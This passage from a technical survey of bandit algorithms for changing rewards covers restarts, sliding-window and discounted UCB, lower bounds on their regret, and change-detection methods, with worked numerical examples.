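Shorter batches increase the learner's loss but use more of the budget. The budget runs out when the batch length B is about (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss is then V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For a million rounds and V = 1, this gives 100 batches of 10,000 rounds, with an advantage of about 0.01 in each. The loss is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 if the adversary uses the same budget on one large change. The two kinds of bound give the same figure here, since √(NT) is also 10,000 for 100 segments. A limit on V is the weaker restriction because it allows more changes in longer games, as long as each one is small.

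EXP3.S also works in this setting with a larger γ, of order (V/T)^(1/3) instead of 1/√T (for fixed K, ignoring logarithmic factors). Besbes and colleagues simulated such a version with two arms whose success probabilities followed opposite sine waves. They kept V at 3 and increased the horizon up to 300 million rounds, with 100 runs for each estimate. Regret grew approximately as T^(2/3), and did so again when the rewards changed only in the first and last thirds of the game.

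The T^(2/3) rate requires noisy rewards, because the adversary hides the small advantages in the noise. Wei and colleagues show that without noise, the unavoidable regret falls to order √(VT).

### When the learner sees every outcome

If the learner saw the rewards of all arms in every round, then in the noiseless example it would notice arm 2's rise after one round and switch, losing 1/2 in total. With bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below √T/4. Wei and colleagues derive matching upper and lower bounds that depend on how noisy the rewards are. The table gives their rates for the two extremes, omitting logarithmic factors and the number of arms.

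| | Learner sees only the chosen arm | Learner sees every arm |
|---|---|---|
| N segments, no noise | √(NT) | N |
| N segments, full noise | √(NT) | √(NT) |
| Variation V, no noise | √(VT) | V |
| Variation V, full noise | V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |

Partial feedback affects the unavoidable loss only in the noiseless rows. In the noisy rows, the adversary can choose gaps between arms so small that even a learner who sees every arm's reward cannot find the best arm in time.

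*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* describes more precisely the loss that changes cause for a learner who sees every observation. The learner sees one noisy observation per round and predicts its mean, which changes abruptly Γ times. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. The paper proves an upper bound of order σ²(Γ + 1) ln T, where σ² measures the noise, and a lower bound of order σ²(Γ + 1) ln(T/(Γ + 1)). Neither bound requires the changes to be large or far apart.

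The logarithm arises because the learner has to estimate a new mean after a change. With n observations, its squared error is about σ²/n. The sum of these errors over a segment of T/(Γ + 1) rounds is about σ² ln(T/(Γ + 1)), so the total over all Γ + 1 segments is about (Γ + 1)σ² ln(T/(Γ + 1)). For a million rounds, ln T is about 14.

This result concerns squared error in tracking a single mean, not regret in choosing among arms, so it doesn't transfer directly. But a similar rate is plausible for arms at a fixed gap. Detecting a shift of size Δ with an error probability of 1/T takes on the order of ln T/Δ² observations. A learner that saw every arm's reward each round would collect them in as many rounds and lose about ln T/Δ per change. With bandit feedback, even one change of fixed size can cause regret of order √T, because the learner has to give up reward to observe the arm that might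 have improved.

This difficulty comes from rewards that rise, since all the constructions above require an arm to improve while it is not being played. Seznec and colleagues study rotting bandits, whose rewards can only fall. Their algorithm, RAW-UCB, computes an upper confidence bound from each possible number of an arm's most recent plays and uses the lowest bound. At fixed gaps, its regret is again of order ln T per segment, without forced exploration or knowledge of the number of breakpoints. They also report from earlier work that logarithmic regret is possible if all arms always change at the same time, since every change then affects the arm being played.

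If the adversary may choose small gaps, falling rewards are no easier than others. Seznec and colleagues prove that order √(NKT) remains unavoidable.

They also tested RAW-UCB on click records from the Yahoo! front page between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when click rates tended to fall. Across 500 runs for each day, a tuned RAW-UCB consistently had lower regret than EXP3.S. Its advantage was especially clear on easy problems, such as a day when one article stayed far ahead of the rest. EXP3.S has to keep playing inferior articles in case one of them improves, and on such a day that exploration brings no benefit.

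## Learners that forget on a schedule

EXP3.S recovers after a change because no arm's weight can fall below a fixed share of the total. A designer can limit the influence of old observations more directly by restarting an algorithm at fixed intervals, giving observations less weight as they age, or using only the most recent rounds. These methods are simple because they don't have to detect a change. But they also discard useful data when nothing has changed, and the learner then has to collect it again.

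### Periodic restarts

A learner that forgets on a schedule divides the game into d blocks of T/d rounds and starts from scratch at the beginning of each block. A change can mislead it only until the next restart. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Mendelson and Tadmor prove two lower bounds for algorithms restarted this way.

One bound applies when the rewards never change. In each block the algorithm faces a new bandit problem with T/d rounds, and some stationary instance costs it at least √(KT/d)/20. Because the algorithm remembers nothing, the same instance is just as hard in the next block. The d blocks together cost at least

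d · √(KT/d)/20 = √(KdT)/20.

For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 158 without restarts and 1,580 with 100 blocks.

The other bound covers algorithms whose worst-case regret with one breakpoint is at least aT for some constant a. For explore-then-commit, a is 1 − 1/K, and for epsilon-greedy it is 1/8. A breakpoint inside one block can then cost aT/d. With Γ breakpoints and at least as many blocks, Mendelson and Tadmor put the total at

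a · ΓT/d + (1 − Γ/d) · √(KdT)/20,

where the second term comes from the blocks without a breakpoint. With more breakpoints than blocks, the total is aT.

This count is slightly too high. To repeat the damaging instance in the next block, the adversary may first have to return the rewards to their starting values, which adds another breakpoint. In general, Γ breakpoints therefore spoil only about half as many blocks as the formula assumes, which changes the constant but not the rate.

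### Regret is linear only if the number of blocks stays fixed

Mendelson and Tadmor wrote that the worst-case regret of restarted algorithms is still linear in T. This is true if d stays fixed as T grows. For example, with two arms and ten blocks, one breakpoint adds at least 5 per cent of T to explore-then-commit's regret, for any T.

But a designer who knows T can use more blocks in longer games. Regret is at most 1 per round and the next restart removes a breakpoint's effects, so a breakpoint inside a block adds at most T/d regret. If d grows with T, this regret shrinks as a fraction of T.

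Suppose that the base algorithm has stationary regret of order √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. Each block then costs about √(T/d), and d blocks cost √(dT). With one spoiled block, the total is of order

√(dT) + T/d.

The terms are equal when d = T^(1/3), which makes each term T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and each term is 1 per cent of T. With K arms and Γ breakpoints, the same calculation gives d = (Γ²T/K)^(1/3) and regret of order (KΓ)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

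Explore-then-commit with a fixed m does worse, because its stationary regret is of order T^(2/3) to begin with. A block costs about (T/d)^(2/3), so the total is of order

d^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + T/d.

Here the best d is T^(1/4), and regret is of order T^(3/4), again up to logarithms. For a million rounds, that means about 32 blocks, and each term is about 31,600. This is about three times as much as with the better base algorithm, but without restarts the regret of explore-then-commit can be almost a million. The two-armed version that decides from the data when to commit has stationary regret of order √T, so with restarts its regret is of order T^(2/3), the same as for the better base algorithm.

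For algorithms that a single change can cause to fail, restarts cannot reduce regret below order T^(2/3). One of Mendelson and Tadmor's lower bounds grows as √d and the other falls as 1/d, so for every d at least one is of order T^(2/3) or more. In the revised version of their paper, they replaced the section on restarts with an analysis of a sliding window.

### Restarts and gradual change

Rexp3, an algorithm by Besbes and colleagues, restarts EXP3 every B rounds to handle rewards that may drift as well as jump. EXP3 is EXP3.S without the extra share of the total weight that each arm receives in every round.

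The block length depends on the variation V, the total amount by which the mean rewards may change. If the means move by v within a block, the arm that was best at the start of the block is never more than 2v behind the current best. Relying on that arm therefore costs at most 2vB in the block, and at most 2VB over the whole game. Learning afresh in every block costs about T·√(K ln K/B). Shorter blocks reduce the first loss and increase the second, and the balance lies near

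B = (K ln K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3).

With two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, a block lasts about 11,150 rounds, and Rexp3 picks an arm uniformly at random in about 0.85 per cent of them. Its regret is at most of order (VK ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which nearly matches the lower bound for limited variation. If the number of breakpoints is fixed instead, regret of order √T is possible, but restarts do not achieve it.

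### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

A restarted learner knows nothing just after a restart and may rely on stale data just before the next one. Two versions of UCB avoid this cycle by forgetting a little in every round. Discounted UCB, or D-UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past observation by a number γ below 1 in each round. It computes, for each arm a in round t,

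- N(a), the sum of γ^(t − s) over all rounds s in which the learner played a
- the discounted mean, which is the sum of γ^(t − s) times the reward over the same rounds, divided by N(a)
- index of a = discounted mean + 2√(ξ ln n / N(a)), where n is the sum of N over all arms.

The constant ξ sets the size of the bonus. In a long game, n approaches 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of rounds the algorithm remembers. With γ = 0.999, that is 1,000 rounds.

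Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB, or SW-UCB, which uses only the last τ rounds:

index of a = mean reward from a in the window + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / N(a)).

N(a) is the number of times the learner played arm a in the window. If N(a) = 0, the index is infinite and the learner plays the arm at once. SW-UCB has to store the last τ choices and rewards, while D-UCB stores only two numbers per arm. Ordinary UCB is the special case with γ = 1 or τ = T.

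D-UCB and SW-UCB measure the age of data in rounds, so an arm's data expire even while the learner plays other arms. The arm's bonus then grows until the learner plays it again, which means that forgetting also causes exploration. Epsilon-greedy with a constant step size instead measures age in plays of the arm.

Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, arm 2 gives 0 until its reward rises to 1, and the game lasts a million rounds. With ξ = 2 and a window of 7,434 rounds, SW-UCB keeps about 59 plays of arm 2 in the window, an average of one every 126 rounds. It can never leave arm 2 unplayed for longer than the window, and a single reward of 1 is enough to keep it on arm 2. The delay therefore reduces the total reward by at most about 3,700. UCB with its full history could miss the same change for about 400,000 rounds.

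### Guarantees when the gap is fixed

Garivier and Moulines prove that SW-UCB plays an arm while it is inferior at most

C · T ln τ/τ + τΓ + ln²τ

times on average, where C is about 4ξ/Δ² plus a constant. Δ is the smallest gap between that arm and the best arm in any round in which the arm is inferior.

The first term arises because the learner forgets. In each of the T/τ windows, it needs about 4ξ ln τ/Δ² plays to establish again that the arm is inferior. The second term allows for a wrong choice in each of the τ rounds after a breakpoint, while old rewards remain in the window. The third covers errors made early on, when the learner has little data.

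A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. If the designer knows T and Γ, Garivier and Moulines recommend

τ = 2√(T ln T/Γ),

which gives regret of order √(ΓT ln T). For a million rounds and one breakpoint the window is 7,434 rounds, and for nine breakpoints it is 2,478. The corresponding choice for D-UCB is γ = 1 − √(Γ/T)/4, or a memory of about 4,000 rounds with one breakpoint. Its bound, of order √(ΓT)·ln T, is larger by a factor of √(ln T).

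D-UCB has the larger bound because its old observations never disappear completely and bias the mean after a breakpoint. The proof uses half of the bonus to cover this bias and half to cover noise, which is why the bonus has a factor of 2. With two arms and a million rounds, the proof allows about 37,000 rounds after a breakpoint for the bias to become small enough. SW-UCB has no such bias once τ rounds have passed since the breakpoint.

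A designer who knows the growth rate of Γ but not T can still use these formulas. One method is to choose the discount as if the game would last 2ᵏ rounds and update it each time the round number reaches the next power of two.

If breakpoints arrive at a steady rate of r per round, the window should not grow with T. The recommended length is 2√(ln(1/r)/r), which is about 607 rounds for one breakpoint every 10,000 rounds. The share of rounds in which the learner plays an inferior arm is then of order √(r ln(1/r)), or about 3 per cent in this example, ignoring constant factors. Regret grows linearly with T, but so does the number of breakpoints.

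### The price of forgetting depends on the gap

The guarantee for SW-UCB contains Δ² in a denominator, so it becomes useless as the gap Δ approaches 0. The actual loss does not grow without limit, because each play of a slightly worse arm loses little reward. The next table shows where the loss peaks. It gives the regret over a million rounds with two arms, noiseless rewards and no change, calculated from the index rules with ξ = 2.

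| Gap | UCB with full history | SW-UCB, τ = 7,434 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 10,400 |
| 0.073 | 330 | 11,000 |
| 0.03 | 660 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,140 | 4,300 |

At a gap of 0.5, SW-UCB spends 0.8 per cent of its rounds on the worse arm. At 0.073 it spends 15 per cent, and at 0.01 about 43 per cent, because a window of 7,434 rounds is too short for the bonuses to shrink below such a small gap. Full-history UCB can distinguish arms with smaller and smaller gaps as it collects more data, but SW-UCB stops improving in this way after its first window.

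In *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020), Russac, Faury and colleagues derive an upper bound for SW-UCB that holds for all gaps at once. They split the arms in each stationary segment into those with a gap above some threshold and those below it. Arms below the threshold cost at most the threshold per round. For the others they use the Garivier–Moulines argument with the gap in that segment, so that a near-tie in one segment doesn't inflate the bound for the rest of the game. Apart from constants and logarithms, the result is

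√K · T/√τ + KτΓ + KT/τ.

The printed theorem has √K in the second term, but the proof gives K. With a window of T^(2/3)/(K^(1/3)·Γ^(2/3)), regret is of order K^(2/3)·Γ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

Russac and colleagues mainly study a broader problem, in which each action is a list of d numbers and the expected reward is a known function of a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights are unknown and change at breakpoints. They find the same two rates for a discounted algorithm in this setting, √(ΓT) if there is a known positive gap and Γ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if there is not. The memory that gives these rates grows as √(T/Γ) for the first and (T/Γ)^(2/3) for the second.

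These are upper bounds, so the larger rate might have come from a loose proof. Russac and colleagues suspected that sliding windows really can lose this much, but noted that a proper lower bound was missing.

### Every window loses order T^(2/3)

The revised paper by Mendelson and Tadmor supplies such a bound for SW-UCB with ξ = 2. For every K ≥ 2 and every window τ from K to T, the worst-case regret with at most one breakpoint is at least

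(1/20) · min( T, (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) ).

The adversary knows the window and chooses between two instances. One is costly for short windows and the other for long ones.

#### A small gap and a short window

In the first instance nothing changes. Arm 1 always pays Δ and the other arms pay 0, with

Δ ≈ 1.5 · √(2(K − 1) ln τ/τ),

or Δ = 1 if this is larger than 1. For two arms, the gap is about 1.5 times the bonus of an arm that the learner has played in every round of the window.

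If the window is full and fewer than 15 per cent of its plays went to inferior arms, some inferior arm has so few plays that its bonus alone exceeds the whole index of arm 1, and the learner plays that arm next. So whenever the learner plays arm 1, at least q = 0.15τ of the preceding τ plays went to inferior arms.

The window-counting lemma, a short counting argument, turns this condition on single rounds into a bound on the whole game. Let S be the total number of inferior plays.

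1. After the first τ rounds, the learner plays arm 1 at least T − τ − S times.
2. Each time, the preceding window contains at least q inferior plays. Added up over all these windows, the count is at least q(T − τ − S).
3. An inferior play stays in the window for τ rounds, so the sum counts it at most τ times. The sum is therefore at most τS.

It follows that q(T − τ − S) ≤ τS, and so

S ≥ q(T − τ)/(τ + q).

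With q = 0.15τ, the learner makes inferior choices in at least 3/23, or 13 per cent, of the rounds after the first window. Each adds Δ to the regret, which is therefore at least of order T·√(K ln τ/τ). A similar count for the first τ rounds handles the case where the window is nearly as long as the game.

The loss comes from repeatedly relearning the same small gap between arms. Each window of τ rounds adds a loss of about √(Kτ ln τ), and the game contains T/τ windows. The rewards have no noise, so one from each arm would reveal which is better, but the bonus still has to allow for possible noise.

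#### An index lock and a long window

The second instance is a variation on the lock that defeats full-history UCB. All arms pay 0 for the first Kc rounds, which leaves their indices tied. Here c is 2.75 ln τ, rounded up. Then one arm starts to pay 1 and the others start to pay

δ = √(2 ln τ/c),

which is at most 0.85. The adversary gives the reward of 1 to an arm that the tie-breaking rule selects with probability at most 1/K.

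With probability at least 1 − 1/K, the learner picks an arm with reward δ and locks onto it, just as full-history UCB does. The lock is certain to hold while the window contains the whole history, up to round τ + 1. After that, the old zeros start to drop out of the window, and at most Kc rounds later they are all gone. Any arm the learner has not picked since the change then has no observations left, so the learner must try it.

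The lock therefore lasts for about τ rounds, and each round adds at least 0.15 to the regret. Mendelson and Tadmor obtain a total regret of more than τ/42. The adversary could cause more regret with a later breakpoint and a smaller δ. For two arms and a window of 7,434 rounds, their values of c and δ give a regret of about 570, while c = 424 and δ = 0.2 give about 2,600. The theorem only requires the regret to be at least some fixed fraction of τ.

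The instance requires Kc to be at most two thirds of the window length τ. For two arms, this condition fails only if τ is 29 or less. With windows this short, the bonuses are so large that the first instance alone causes linear regret.

#### Balancing the two

The table compares the two losses for two arms, noiseless rewards and a million rounds. For each window, the adversary chooses the most damaging gap in the first instance and the most damaging c and δ in the second. The entries are calculated from the index rule.

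| Window τ | Small gap, no change | Index lock, one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26,500 | 250 |
| 7,434 | 11,000 | 2,600 |
| 20,000 | 7,100 | 7,800 |
| 100,000 | 3,400 | 42,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 465,000 |

The best window is a little under 20,000 rounds, and the regret on the worse of the two instances is still about 7,300. In the last row the window covers the whole game, so the algorithm is ordinary UCB and its regret is linear.

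To obtain a bound for every τ, Mendelson and Tadmor use the fact that the larger of two positive numbers X and Y is at least X^(2/3)·Y^(1/3). Here X is proportional to T·√(K ln T/τ) and Y to τ. In the product, the factor τ^(−1/3) from X cancels the factor τ^(1/3) from Y, which leaves

(K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

times a constant. Tuning the window therefore cannot improve the rate. EXP3.S achieves order √(KT ln(KT)) on the same class of instances. It doesn't discard its evidence after a fixed time, so in a long stationary stretch it can go on learning about a small gap, while SW-UCB has to start again in every window.

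### Who chooses the gap

The new lower bound is consistent with the √(T ln T) rate that Garivier and Moulines proved for SW-UCB with one breakpoint, because the two results treat the gap differently.

The Garivier–Moulines bound is for a fixed gap Δ as T grows. The constant in front of √(T ln T) contains 1/Δ, which doesn't affect the rate because Δ is fixed. In the lower bound, the adversary picks the gap after seeing T and τ, and the gap is constant within each game but smaller in longer games. With the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend, the damaging gap is about 0.073 for a million rounds and about 0.0026 for a trillion, so the 1/Δ factor in the upper bound grows as well.

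Putting the adversary's gap into the fixed-gap expression reconciles the rates. Up to constants, the price of forgetting at a fixed gap is

(K − 1) · T ln τ/(Δτ).

If Δ is √((K − 1) ln τ/τ), this becomes T·√((K − 1) ln τ/τ), which is the regret on the stationary instance. With the recommended window, it is of order √(K − 1)·T^(3/4)·(ln T)^(1/4). Mendelson and Tadmor prove a lower bound of that order, with a constant of 1/20, for T ≥ 128 and windows between K and T/2. A window that is nearly optimal for fixed gaps therefore has worst-case regret of order T^(3/4) when the adversary can choose the gap, which is worse than the T^(2/3) that a longer window achieves.

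For a gap fixed in advance, the recommended window can hardly be improved. Mendelson and Tadmor also show that if Δ is at least 2√((K − 1) ln τ/τ) and the window is at most half the game, a stationary instance with that gap costs at least

(K − 1) · T ln τ/(6Δτ).

The index lock causes a loss of order τ. This loss doesn't depend on tiny gaps, because the best arm's lead after the change is at least 0.14 there. The larger of the two losses is smallest when τ is of order √(T ln T), as Garivier and Moulines recommend, and the regret is then of the same order.

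The two recommendations can be close in practice. For two arms, one breakpoint and a million rounds, the formula for fixed gaps gives a window of 7,434 rounds, and the formula from Russac and colleagues gives 7,937. For a trillion rounds, the windows differ more, at about 10.5 million and 79 million rounds.

### What remains unmatched

For one breakpoint, the published upper bound for SW-UCB grows with the number of arms as K^(2/3) and the lower bound as K^(1/3). Mendelson and Tadmor don't claim to have settled which rate is right, and the upper bound leaves its logarithmic factors unspecified.

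Most of this difference seems to come from one step in the upper bound. Russac and colleagues allow each of the K arms up to τ wrong plays after a breakpoint, or Kτ in total. But the learner plays only one arm per round, so it can make at most τ wrong plays in the τ rounds after the breakpoint. This correction reduces the second term of their bound from KτΓ to τΓ. A window of about (K ln T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) would then give an upper bound of the same order as the lower bound for one breakpoint, including K and the logarithm.

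For more breakpoints, the two bounds still differ because the upper bound grows as Γ^(1/3), while the lower bound doesn't increase with Γ. The lower bound still holds for these larger classes because they contain every instance with one breakpoint. The theorem covers only SW-UCB, so it doesn't show that D-UCB, or a sliding window with another exploration method, must also lose order T^(2/3).

The comparison with EXP3.S also concerns growth in T. The upper bound on regret for EXP3.S grows as √K, where K is the number of arms, while the lower bound for SW-UCB grows more slowly, as K^(1/3). The logarithmic factors also differ. At a given T, adding arms therefore reduces the advantage that the theorem establishes for EXP3.S.

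### The difference in very long games

A better exponent matters only when the game is long enough for it to outweigh the constants. For two arms, one breakpoint and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees that SW-UCB loses at least about 1,500 on some instance. Auer and colleagues proved that EXP3.S loses at most 15,400, so these bounds do not show that EXP3.S is better at this length.

The lower bound for SW-UCB exceeds the upper bound for EXP3.S only after about 1.6 trillion rounds, which would take about 50 years at a thousand choices per second. For ten or more arms, Mendelson and Tadmor improve the constant from 1/20 to 1/13, and with ten arms the bounds cross at about 700 billion rounds.

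The true crossing is probably much earlier, because the constants in the proof are conservative. Direct calculation of the losses on the two instances, as in the table of windows, shows that even the best window loses more than the EXP3.S guarantee allows from just under 100 million rounds onward. This is still a worst-case result, and a designer whose arms differ by clear margins may never encounter it.

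Simulations by Garivier and Moulines suggest the opposite for short games. Over 10,000 rounds, D-UCB and SW-UCB had lower regret than a tuned EXP3.S, both with three arms and abrupt changes and with two arms and smooth cycles. In the three-armed case, the window was about 1,200 rounds long, nearly three times the length their formula gives for two breakpoints. They tuned all the forgetting algorithms to the known horizon and number of changes, so the results show how well these methods can perform when the designer knows both.

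## Learners that test for changes

A learner can keep its data, test them for a change, and start over only when the test finds one, whereas a sliding window discards old rewards even when nothing has changed. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure of this kind, in which a designer can use any of several stationary bandit algorithms and change detectors.

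### One cycle of detect-and-restart

The procedure reserves a share α of the rounds for forced exploration. One cycle works as follows:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks of K/α rounds, rounded up. In the first K rounds of each block, play every arm once.
2. In the other rounds of the block, let the bandit algorithm choose. It uses only the rewards from its own choices.
3. After every play, forced or not, add the reward to that arm's record and run the detector on the record.
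4. If the detector finds a change in any arm, erase the data on all arms, restart the bandit algorithm and begin a new cycle.

This example has two arms and 10,000 rounds, with α = 0.02 and UCB as the bandit algorithm. As in the earlier UCB example, arm 1 always gives 1/2, while arm 2 gives 0 for 5,000 rounds and then 1. Each block lasts 100 rounds and begins with one forced play of each arm. By the time of the change, arm 2 has given 109 zeros, 50 in forced plays and 59 when UCB chose it. The next forced plays of arm 2 come in rounds 5,002, 5,102 and 5,202, and each gives a 1. With the detector described below, the third 1 triggers an alarm. UCB then restarts with no data and soon settles on arm 2. The delay loses about 100 in reward.

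### How a detector uses old data

Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, use a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. It splits an arm's n rewards at every possible point and measures how much better two separate averages fit the record than a single one does:

G = maxₛ [ s · kl(mean of first s, overall mean) + (n − s) · kl(mean of the rest, overall mean) ].

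Here kl(x, y) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between coin flips with success probabilities x and y. The test raises an alarm when G reaches ln(n^(3/2)/p), where p is the false-alarm probability the designer accepts. Besson and colleagues recommend this threshold for practical use, although their proof uses a higher one.

The next table applies the test, with p = 0.01, to an arm that has returned only zeros and then returns only ones.

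| Old zeros | Ones until the empirical mean reaches 1/2 | Ones until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

A long record of zeros makes the empirical mean slower to respond to a few ones, but it also makes those ones stronger evidence of a change. Old data therefore help a change detector, even though they slow an algorithm that only averages.

A full reset also frees UCB from the lock that Mendelson and Tadmor constructed. In the earlier 10,000-round example, half the time UCB locks onto arm 2, whose reward has risen only from 0 to 0.175. The GLR test detects that rise after 25 plays of the arm. By direct calculation, the expected regret falls from about 3,600 to about 30, excluding regret from forced exploration. If the learner erased only arm 2's record, arm 1 would keep its 600 recorded rewards of zero, and UCB would lock onto arm 2 again until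 forced plays revealed the change in arm 1.

### Why a detector needs forced exploration

The detector can test only the rewards the learner receives, and an unplayed arm gives none. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, call this the problem of insufficient samples. UCB plays an inferior arm on the order of ln T times in T rounds. A good detector needs on the order of ln T new rewards from an arm to detect a change of fixed size. As Huang and colleagues point out, UCB alone would therefore take on the order of T rounds to collect those rewards, and regret would be linear in T.

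A rough calculation shows how much forced exploration is worthwhile. Suppose a neglected arm's mean reward rises by δ.

- The average of n rewards has a typical error of about 1/√n. To recognise the rise while keeping errors as rare as 1/T, the detector needs about ln T/δ² new rewards.
- Forced exploration supplies one reward per arm every K/α rounds, so the delay is about K ln T/(αδ²) rounds.
- Forced plays take up αT rounds over the whole game.

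If each of these rounds loses at most 1, the total is at most about

αT + K ln T/(αδ²).

The two terms are equal when α = √(K ln T/T)/δ, and the total is then of order √(KT ln T)/δ. For Γ changes, the same argument gives √(ΓKT ln T)/δ.

With two arms and a million rounds, detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 55 samples. The best α is then about 1 per cent, which gives a delay of about 10,500 rounds and a total loss of at most about 21,000. Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,380 samples, which raises the best α to about 5 per cent and the bound on the loss to 105,000.

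The second figure is too pessimistic, because missing a rise of 0.1 loses at most 0.1 per round. The learner can also ignore shifts smaller than some δ, which loses at most δT. With this refinement, the total for one change is about

αT + K ln T/(αδ) + δT.

The best choice sets both α and δ to (K ln T/T)^(1/3), which makes each term (K ln T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). A sliding window achieves the same rate when the adversary chooses the gap. A detector with a constant rate of forced exploration therefore attains √T in this calculation only if the size of the change stays fixed as T grows.

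### Three detectors compared

CUSUM-UCB, by Liu and colleagues, averages an arm's first rewards to obtain a baseline. It then keeps a running total for increases,

new total = max(0, old total + reward − baseline − d),

and a similar one for decreases. The tolerance d makes the total drift downwards while nothing changes, and the total can't fall below 0. However many old rewards there are, new ones therefore never have a deficit to make up. The algorithm raises an alarm when either total reaches a threshold h. With a baseline of 0, d = 0.1 and h = 9.2, this takes 11 ones.

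*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018) proposes M-UCB, or monitored UCB, which uses a simpler test. The test sums each half of an arm's last w rewards and raises an alarm if the two sums differ by more than a threshold b.

GLR-klUCB, by Besson and colleagues, combines the GLR test with klUCB, a version of UCB whose confidence bounds are tighter for rewards of 0 or 1.

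| | CUSUM-UCB | M-UCB | GLR-klUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an alarm resets | The changed arm | All arms | All arms, or only the changed arm |
| What the designer must know | T, Γ and the smallest shift | T, Γ and the smallest shift | T |
| Regret bound for fixed gaps and shifts | √(ΓT ln(T/Γ)) | √((Γ + 1)KT ln T) | √(ΓKT ln T) |

The bounds omit constant factors, and the one for GLR-klUCB applies to full resets. All three assume that changes are far enough apart. The proof for CUSUM-UCB also assumes that every reward is 0 or 1. Besson and colleagues found mistakes in this proof, which uses a standard inequality that requires a fixed number of observations, although the number here is random.

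GLR-klUCB doesn't need Γ as an input because it raises its forced exploration rate, α, after each alarm. In the k-th cycle, α is proportional to √(kK ln T/T). If the algorithm detects every change and raises no false alarms, α never exceeds √(Γ + 1) times its starting value, so forced exploration adds regret of at most order √(ΓKT ln T). The detection delay after the k-th change is proportional to 1/√k, and the sum of 1/√k over Γ changes is at most 2√Γ, so the total delay is of the same order.

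The algorithm isn't given δ either, so it can't adjust α to the size of the shift. Its full bound contains a factor of 1/δ², whereas the rough calculation above has 1/δ. If the smallest shift is 0.1, that factor is 100 instead of 10.

Huang and colleagues use the same increasing exploration. They withhold the rewards from forced exploration from their bandit algorithm, so its known regret bound still holds within each segment and they can add up five separate losses: false alarms, late detections, the bandit algorithm's regret, detection delays and forced exploration. If the chances of false alarms and late detections are below 1/T, the total is again of order √(ΓKT ln T).

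### A test on click records

Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click records from the Yahoo! front page. They chose six articles and computed each one's click rate for every half-day over five days. If the rate differed by less than 0.01 from the previous half-day, they kept the old value. The resulting environment had 432,000 rounds and nine stationary segments. Averaged over 100 runs, M-UCB's regret was about 50 per cent lower than that of EXP3.S and about 60 per cent lower than that of sliding-window and discounted UCB.

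The result is weak evidence for change detection. M-UCB compared two sets of 400 rewards and would raise an alarm only if their sums differed by more than about 108. No click rate changed by as much as 0.1, so the expected difference was always below 40 and an alarm was practically impossible. M-UCB therefore ran essentially as ordinary UCB with forced exploration. It could compare the articles using rewards from the whole game, while the sliding window held only about 1,670 rounds, too few to separate click rates that differed by a few hundredths.

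In a similar experiment with five articles, Liu and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a·tᵇ + c to each algorithm's regret. The exponent b was 0.69 for CUSUM-UCB, 0.85 for EXP3.S and 1 for sliding-window and discounted UCB. With 100 articles, the gap between CUSUM-UCB and EXP3.S narrowed, with exponents of 0.85 for CUSUM-UCB and 0.90 for EXP3.S. Liu and colleagues used prior knowledge of the data to set CUSUM-UCB's tolerance and baseline length.

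### Exploration that fades until the next alarm

*Diminishing Exploration* offers another way to do without Γ. The learner explores often just after a reset and less often the longer it goes without an alarm. It plays every arm once in each session. If a session starts u rounds after the last reset, the next one starts at

u + (K/α)√u + K²/(4α²), rounded up,

where α now sets the overall amount of exploration. Apart from rounding, the square root of the starting time grows by K/(2α) from one session to the next. After s rounds without an alarm, there have been about 2α√s/K sessions, which took up about 2α√s rounds.

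With Γ + 1 segments, total exploration is at most 2α√((Γ + 1)T), which it reaches when all segments are equally long. The schedule therefore explores more when there are more changes, without the designer specifying their number. Setting α to about √(K ln T) gives regret of order √((Γ + 1)KT ln T) for fixed shifts. The paper proves this rate for the detectors of M-UCB and GLR-klUCB.

The delay grows with the length of the quiet period. Suppose there are two arms, a million rounds and α = 5.26, and the detector needs 55 rewards from the changed arm. After 10,000 quiet rounds, sessions are 38 rounds apart and detection takes about 2,100 rounds. After 250,000 quiet rounds, sessions are 190 rounds apart and detection takes about 10,500. A quiet period 25 times as long therefore makes the delay five times as long. With the same increase, epsilon-greedy with plain averages takes about 25 times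 as long to recover if ε is constant, and about 625 times as long if ε falls as 1/t.

Even with the schedule, the designer has to know the smallest shift to use M-UCB's test, and both proofs require changes to be sufficiently far apart. The paper also tested the schedule on the Yahoo! records, multiplying all click rates by ten to make the articles easier to distinguish. Regret was similar to or lower than with constant exploration, even though the constant rates were set using the number of changes.

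*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) extends the schedule to arms with internal states. An arm's reward depends on its state, which changes at random even when the learner doesn't play the arm. A detector can mistake these ordinary changes of state for a change in the environment. Li and colleagues measure only the loss from exploration and detection, by comparing the learner with an oracle that runs the same bandit algorithm and restarts it at the true breakpoints. This excess regret is of order √(L(Γ + 1)KT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the longest time any arm takes to settle into its long-run pattern of states.

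### An unknown number of changes of any size

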